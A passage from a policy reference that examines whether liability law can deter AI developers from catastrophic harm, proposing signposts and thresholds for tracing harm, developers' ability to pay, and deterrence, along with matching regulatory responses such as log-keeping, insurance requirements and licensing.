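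The best precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded after Three Mile Island. It inspects plants and spreads good practices. According to Trout, it once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by telling the board and the regulator about warnings the two executives had ignored. AI developers now have less power than that over each other. But most utilities then had regional monopolies, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. A frontier developer that let a rival inspect its unreleased model could lose its lead.

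Antitrust law could also discourage cooperation. Sharing a tool that detects deception would probably be legal. An agreement to delay a dangerous model could do more for safety, but it looks much more like competitors agreeing to restrict supply. Friedman thinks courts would uphold genuine safety agreements but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A mutual insurer would already have some protection, because a 1945 law shields insurance from much of federal antitrust law, though not from claims that companies organised a boycott.

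Developers currently have less guidance on collaborating with competitors than they used to. According to the Mercatus Center, the federal antitrust agencies have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on the subject and asked in February 2026 for comments on whether to replace them.

### When the whole pool is in trouble

A pool works best when one member fails and the others stay financially healthy, but an AI disaster could hurt all of them. Customers might stop using frontier models, and governments might order every developer to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI could then lose much of their revenue just as they had to pay for a rival's disaster. The pool would depend mostly on companies like Alphabet that have other large businesses, and those companies might leave frontier AI before a disaster occurred.

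Japan's nuclear operators had this problem after Fukushima. By May 2012 all of the country's reactors were offline, so the companies that had to help pay for the disaster were losing money themselves. A fund that collects money in advance is safer, but it can still run out. In 2009 so many American banks failed that the federal deposit insurance fund fell below zero, and regulators made banks pay about $45 billion in future premiums early. Thousands of banks shared that cost, but an AI pool might have five members.

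Some of the most dangerous models may also come from outside the pool. Fast Company Middle East reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model. An American law could not easily make Moonshot contribute, and Friedman's rule would not make American developers pay for a disaster caused by Moonshot's model. If Congress extended the rule to cover such disasters, victims would have someone to collect from, but American developers would be paying for harm from a model they could not inspect or withdraw.

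A government fund could pay the victims of an attack even if nobody identified the model used. But the fund would not have given Moonshot, or an American lab that released a similar model and later went out of business, any reason to be more careful.

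## Which signs would show that liability cannot deter?

Before a catastrophe happens, governments need to know whether liability makes developers careful. They can watch for signs of whether investigators can still trace harm to a developer and whether the developer could pay for it. Several signs already suggest that liability would fail to deter trillion-dollar disasters. The data needed to check other signs does not seem to exist.

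### What makes a signpost useful

A useful signpost gives enough warning to act on. In the 1980s the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the North Sea that would be profitable only if gas stayed expensive. Prices could collapse if Western Europe started buying far more Soviet gas, so Shell's planners listed politicians and economists who might open up the Soviet economy. By 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, who was on the list, had taken power and hired one of the economists. Shell could therefore reconsider its plans before any increase in Soviet gas sales brought prices down.

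Each signpost should also test only one assumption. A developer might go bankrupt because of lawsuits, weak sales or both, so bankruptcy alone is weak evidence about liability. A signpost must be measurable and should be hard for companies to manipulate. For example, a guarantee signed by a bank is harder to fake than a developer's published promise to compensate victims.

Finally, governments should agree in advance what they will do if a signpost crosses its threshold. Since 1991, for example, American law has required regulators to tighten restrictions on a bank as its capital falls through set levels, and normally to close it within 90 days if its tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets. Without such an agreement, a bad reading may only lead to more debate. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

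### Protecting an assumption or preparing for its failure

In Dewar's method, planners pair signposts with *shaping actions*, which protect an assumption, and *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure. Suppose you plan to drive to dinner in an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action. When planners cannot influence an assumption, such as good weather, they can only hedge.

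A law that makes developers keep logs is a shaping action for liability, because it makes harm easier to trace. A public fund for victims of untraced attacks is a hedging action, but it replaces only the compensation that liability would provide. To replace the deterrence, a government needs another way to make developers careful, such as a licence they could lose.

Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model after release, so a government that wants to control the most dangerous models has to be ready before they are released. A licensing agency could take years to set up, so Congress might create its legal powers and hire its engineers now, but let licensing begin only if certain signs reach their thresholds.

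### Ten signposts

The thresholds in the table are this reference's own proposals, because no regulator appears to have set any. The 50% thresholds for identifying models and paying for losses are round numbers. A developer at just one of them expects to pay for half of the harm it causes, so it will take any precaution that prevents at least $2 of harm per dollar spent. If investigators can trace only half of the harm and the developer can pay for only half of that, it expects to pay for a quarter and would pass up any precaution that prevents less than $4 of harm per dollar.

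| What it tests | Measure | Proposed threshold | Reading in December 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Share of serious AI incidents in which investigators identify the model and developer within a year | Below 50% | Unknown | Compulsory incident reports and record-keeping |
| Tracing | Share of decided injury claims that fail only on causation | Above 50%, after at least 10 decisions | Too few decisions to tell | Presumptions of causation or proportional liability |
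| Tracing | Time for open-weight models to match the dangerous abilities of the best closed ones | Under 12 months | Probably crossed: they trail by some months in general ability | Safety tests before anyone releases the weights |
| Tracing | How long developers keep logs | Under two years | Crossed for some customers: OpenAI's normal period for companies building on its models was 30 days in 2025 | A legal minimum |
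| Paying | Reachable assets plus insurance, divided by a credible worst loss | Below 50% | Crossed for a $1 trillion loss: Alphabet 42%, Anthropic 24%, OpenAI 10% | Asset or insurance requirements |
| Paying | Most cover that insurers offer one developer for a catastrophe | Below $20 billion | Crossed: reports put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at $300 million or less | An industry fund or a state insurer that charges for risk |
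| Paying | Dangerous work in a subsidiary with under 10% of its group's net assets and no guarantee from the parent | One frontier developer | No clear case | Make the parent liable |
| Deterrence | Laws or appeal rulings that block catastrophe claims or cap them below a developer's assets | One in force | No clear case | Repeal, or safety rules that do not depend on lawsuits |
| Deterrence | Developers that change a product or release within a year of a major suit over the same danger | None of the five largest | Not crossed, but the changes had several causes | Regulate that danger directly |
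| Deterrence | Time from filing to judgment, divided by the time between a developer's major models | Above 2 | Probably crossed | Set liability rules in advance and let a regulator pause releases |

The two-year threshold for logs matches the time many American states allow for filing an injury suit. The 12-month threshold for open-weight models is more of a judgment call. While a dangerous ability exists only in hosted models, developers can study their logs to learn how criminals try to use it. Once an open-weight model is equally capable, a careful attacker has no reason to leave such a record.

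### Could Anthropic pay?

A regulator has to estimate the worst credible loss before it can calculate the payment ratio. The developer should not make this estimate, because it benefits from a low figure. An independent panel could make it instead, based on what tests show the model can do. If the panel estimated $1 trillion for Anthropic's best model, Anthropic's $240 billion in cash would give it a ratio of 24%. A $20 billion insurance policy would raise the ratio to 26%, still far below the threshold.

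The result depends heavily on the loss the panel chooses. A developer passes if the loss is no more than twice what it can pay. Alphabet would pass for losses up to $830 billion, Anthropic up to $480 billion and OpenAI up to $200 billion, but a small lab that can pay $1 billion would pass only up to $2 billion. If experts disagreed about whether the worst loss was $100 billion or $1 trillion, the regulator should publish the results for both.

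The ratio can make a developer look safer than it is. For a $100 billion loss, Anthropic's ratio is 240%, yet victims might collect only $44 billion if they had to share its cash with suppliers in bankruptcy. Assets can also lose value before the official figures show it. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as "well capitalised" shortly before it failed in March 2023, because its capital ratio ignored most of the fall in the value of its bonds. An AI regulator should therefore subtract other creditors' likely claims, count only assets that would survive a disaster, and leave out any insurance policy that excludes that kind of disaster.

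A bankruptcy can also be a misleading sign that chatbot companies can't pay for the harm they do, because it may have other causes. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, it partly blamed "potential litigation related liabilities" in court, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). But the company also blamed high development costs, as Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports, and had more than $50 million in debt. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company's founders and dozens of employees had left for Google in a $2.7 billion deal a few weeks before Megan Garcia sued.

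The families had also settled before the bankruptcy. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reports that a referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October, the day before the company filed. Garcia's suit and three other families' suits were then dismissed, and the families cannot sue again over the same claims. Google was a defendant and joined the settlement, so it may have paid some of the money, but the terms are not on the public docket. The share of agreed or awarded damages that victims receive would be a better sign than bankruptcy.

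The Google deal is not evidence that rich developers are hiding their assets by leaving risky work in poorer companies. Character.AI was not a Google subsidiary, the deal came before the suits, and the families were able to sue Google anyway.

### How often can investigators find the model?

Measuring how often investigators identify the model requires a list of serious incidents and a common definition of "identify". Suppose there are 40 such incidents in a year. In 30, the developer hosted the model, and investigators identified it in 27. In the other 10, someone ran an open-weight model privately, and investigators identified it in one. The overall share is 28 out of 40, or 70%, well above the threshold.

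Investigators identify 90% of the hosted models but only 10% of the private ones, and a terrorist who knew these rates would use a private copy. The regulator should therefore apply the threshold separately to hosted and private models instead of to the average.

The list will also leave out attacks in which nobody noticed that AI was involved. If there were 20 of these, the true share would be 28 out of 60, or 47%, which is below the threshold. One way to find them would be to check a random sample of serious cyberattacks each year for signs of AI.

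A low share can also be a false alarm. If investigators identified the model in 4 out of 10 incidents, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. With 40 out of 100, the range would be about 30% to 50%. A new reporting rule could add many obscure incidents to the list and lower the share, even if investigators were as good as before. CSIS cites a count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from 2024, but part of that increase may come from better reporting.

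Developers could manipulate the measure by deciding that an embarrassing incident was not serious enough to report. In November 2026 a White House group urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such limits could improve the data if companies mainly fear regulators, but would help less if they mainly fear lawsuits from victims. Extending the limits to those lawsuits would weaken the deterrent.

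Victims may lose in court even if investigators identify the model, so the share of claims that fail on causation should be a separate signpost. It isn't informative yet, because as of 25 October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to Moen. It could also mislead later. If developers settle the strongest claims and fight the weak ones, plaintiffs will lose most of the decided cases even if liability works well.

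### Are lawsuits changing developers' decisions?

Developers may stay careless even if harm is traceable and they can pay for it. The most direct test of deterrence is whether they change their products or delay releases after a lawsuit, but such changes can have other causes. OpenAI and Character.AI, for example, were also facing bad publicity when they added protections for teenagers.

New laws make the effect of lawsuits even harder to isolate. In September 2026 California enacted a chatbot law named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI took part in the negotiations (Forlini 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). AI companies must now have guardrails against teenage suicide and self-harm, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*. If OpenAI adds another safeguard next year, it may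 be obeying the law. The suits may have contributed to that safeguard by drawing attention to the problem, but they would have worked through regulation rather than the fear of damages.

A regulator could best test whether liability deters by looking at a danger that no new law addresses and few journalists have noticed. For example, if a developer lost a suit for carelessly testing an AI agent, the regulator could check whether rival developers changed their own tests within a year. The rivals' behaviour would be stronger evidence than the defendant's, because a defendant may change a product just to look better in court.

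Slow courts could also weaken deterrence. Garcia filed her suit on 22 October 2024, and it ended without a judgment on 15 October 2026, almost 24 months later. A developer that released a major model every six months would have released four in that time. The ratio would be at least 4, above the threshold of 2. One case cannot show how long AI suits usually take, but most of the others are still in their early stages.

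Liability may still deter when the ratio is high, because developers can respond to damages they expect to pay years from now. For a company that discounts future costs at 15% a year, a $1 billion judgment due in five years is equivalent to paying about $500 million today. Delay weakens deterrence more if the company expects to run out of money first, or if each judgment concerns a model it no longer sells. Legislators can reduce uncertainty by defining liability in advance, but a regulator may still need to stop a dangerous release while a case is pending.

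Courts or legislatures could also remove the threat of damages. Section 230 shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, but courts have so far refused to apply it to chatbots, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). The constitutional right to free speech could also shield developers. In Garcia's case, Character.AI argued that this right barred all her claims. Judge Conway was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, and the settlement left the question open. If an appeals court ruled that such output was protected speech, many claims against developers could fail however strong the evidence of harm.

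Bills are weaker evidence than laws because they can stall, as the Illinois liability shield did. Weil called that shield "pretty indefensible" in Fortune. In Congress, the Senate talks could lead to a law that overrides state rules, while the draft CLAIM Act would make it easier to sue. On the day the draft's sponsor released it, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. It would be sensible to prepare a response when one chamber passes a shield and to act when it becomes law.

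### Signs that liability is working

A rise in lawsuits is an ambiguous sign. CSIS reports that American suits involving generative AI grew by 137% from 2024 to 2025. This could mean that victims find it easier to sue, that AI is doing more harm, or that more people use AI. Many of the suits concern copyright, which has little to do with catastrophic harm.

There would be stronger evidence that liability can deter if victims proved what a model did, won damages and collected them within a few years. The evidence would be stronger still if developers that nobody had sued then fixed the same problem. A published settlement, unlike the secret one in Garcia's case, could have a similar effect.

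Developers might also start keeping better records or delay a release because their lawyers thought the risk of damages was too high. Outsiders might learn of such a delay only from documents disclosed in a later lawsuit. A regulator could ask developers each year for the reasons behind their major release decisions, but developers would have to trust that their answers would not become evidence against them.

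Insurers have shown a few early signs of progress. CSIS notes that CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its insurance products in June 2026, and that underwriters at Beazley now ask about a client's AI governance before offering cover. These policies are mainly for businesses that use AI. A more relevant sign would be an insurer that inspected frontier developers, covered a catastrophe causing billions of dollars in damage, and charged careful developers substantially less.

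A new liability law would allow a better test, as the Texas bond law did for drillers. If a large state passed the ARCH Act, researchers could compare developers just above its 10^26 FLOP threshold with those just below it. Comparing states would work poorly for AI because developers usually release the same model across the country. If only the developers above the threshold increased their safety testing, that would suggest the law had an effect. But there are so few frontier developers that one company's decision could change the result.

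### Matching the response to the failure

If investigators can't trace harm from hosted models, developers should have to keep logs and copies of each model version for at least two years. If a developer deleted required records, courts could presume that its model caused the harm unless the developer proved otherwise. This would remove the advantage of destroying evidence. Records from early development, which Kierans and colleagues recommend, would help show whether the developer had been careful.

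If the evidence is complete but victims still lose on causation, the law has to change what they must prove. A presumption of causation may go too far if a model probably made no difference. If a model was responsible for only a third of successful attacks, as in the earlier example, proportional liability would make the developer pay for a third of the harm, while a presumption the developer couldn't rebut would make it pay for all of the harm. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security. A similar rule for stolen models would stop a developer from blaming only the thief.

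If developers can't pay, governments can require minimum assets or insurance. This works best for losses of up to about $20 billion, Trout's estimate of the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. To reach the 50% threshold for a $1 trillion loss, a developer would need $500 billion in reachable assets and insurance. Even Alphabet, with $415 billion in net assets and a $20 billion policy, would fall $65 billion short. A strict requirement of that size would probably stop every developer from releasing a model that could cause such a loss. If a government wants that result, it should openly debate the requirement as a ban. Otherwise it needs a lower requirement, combined with safety rules.

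If developers can pay damages and victims can win in court, but release decisions still don't change, then better evidence of who caused the harm or more money for damages won't fix the problem. The people in charge may be overconfident or care mainly about the next few months. A yearly fee based on risk would charge developers before any harm occurs, and personal penalties would make executives bear some of the consequences themselves.

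Licensing or release rules are the remaining option when neither tracing nor payment can be made workable. This is most likely when a small lab plans to publish the weights of a model that could help someone cause mass deaths. Logs would not identify someone who runs the model privately, and no affordable insurance policy would cover the harm. A regulator could require the lab to test the model with its safeguards removed and forbid the release if the results were bad enough. The terms under discussion in the Senate, as Stan describes them, would give the government this kind of power.

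Such a rule need not cover everything a developer does. A government could rely mainly on liability for a rich company's hosted chatbot, because the logs survive and the company can pay for the harm from most accidents. The same company might still need permission to publish the model's weights, because publishing them would destroy the evidence that liability depends on.
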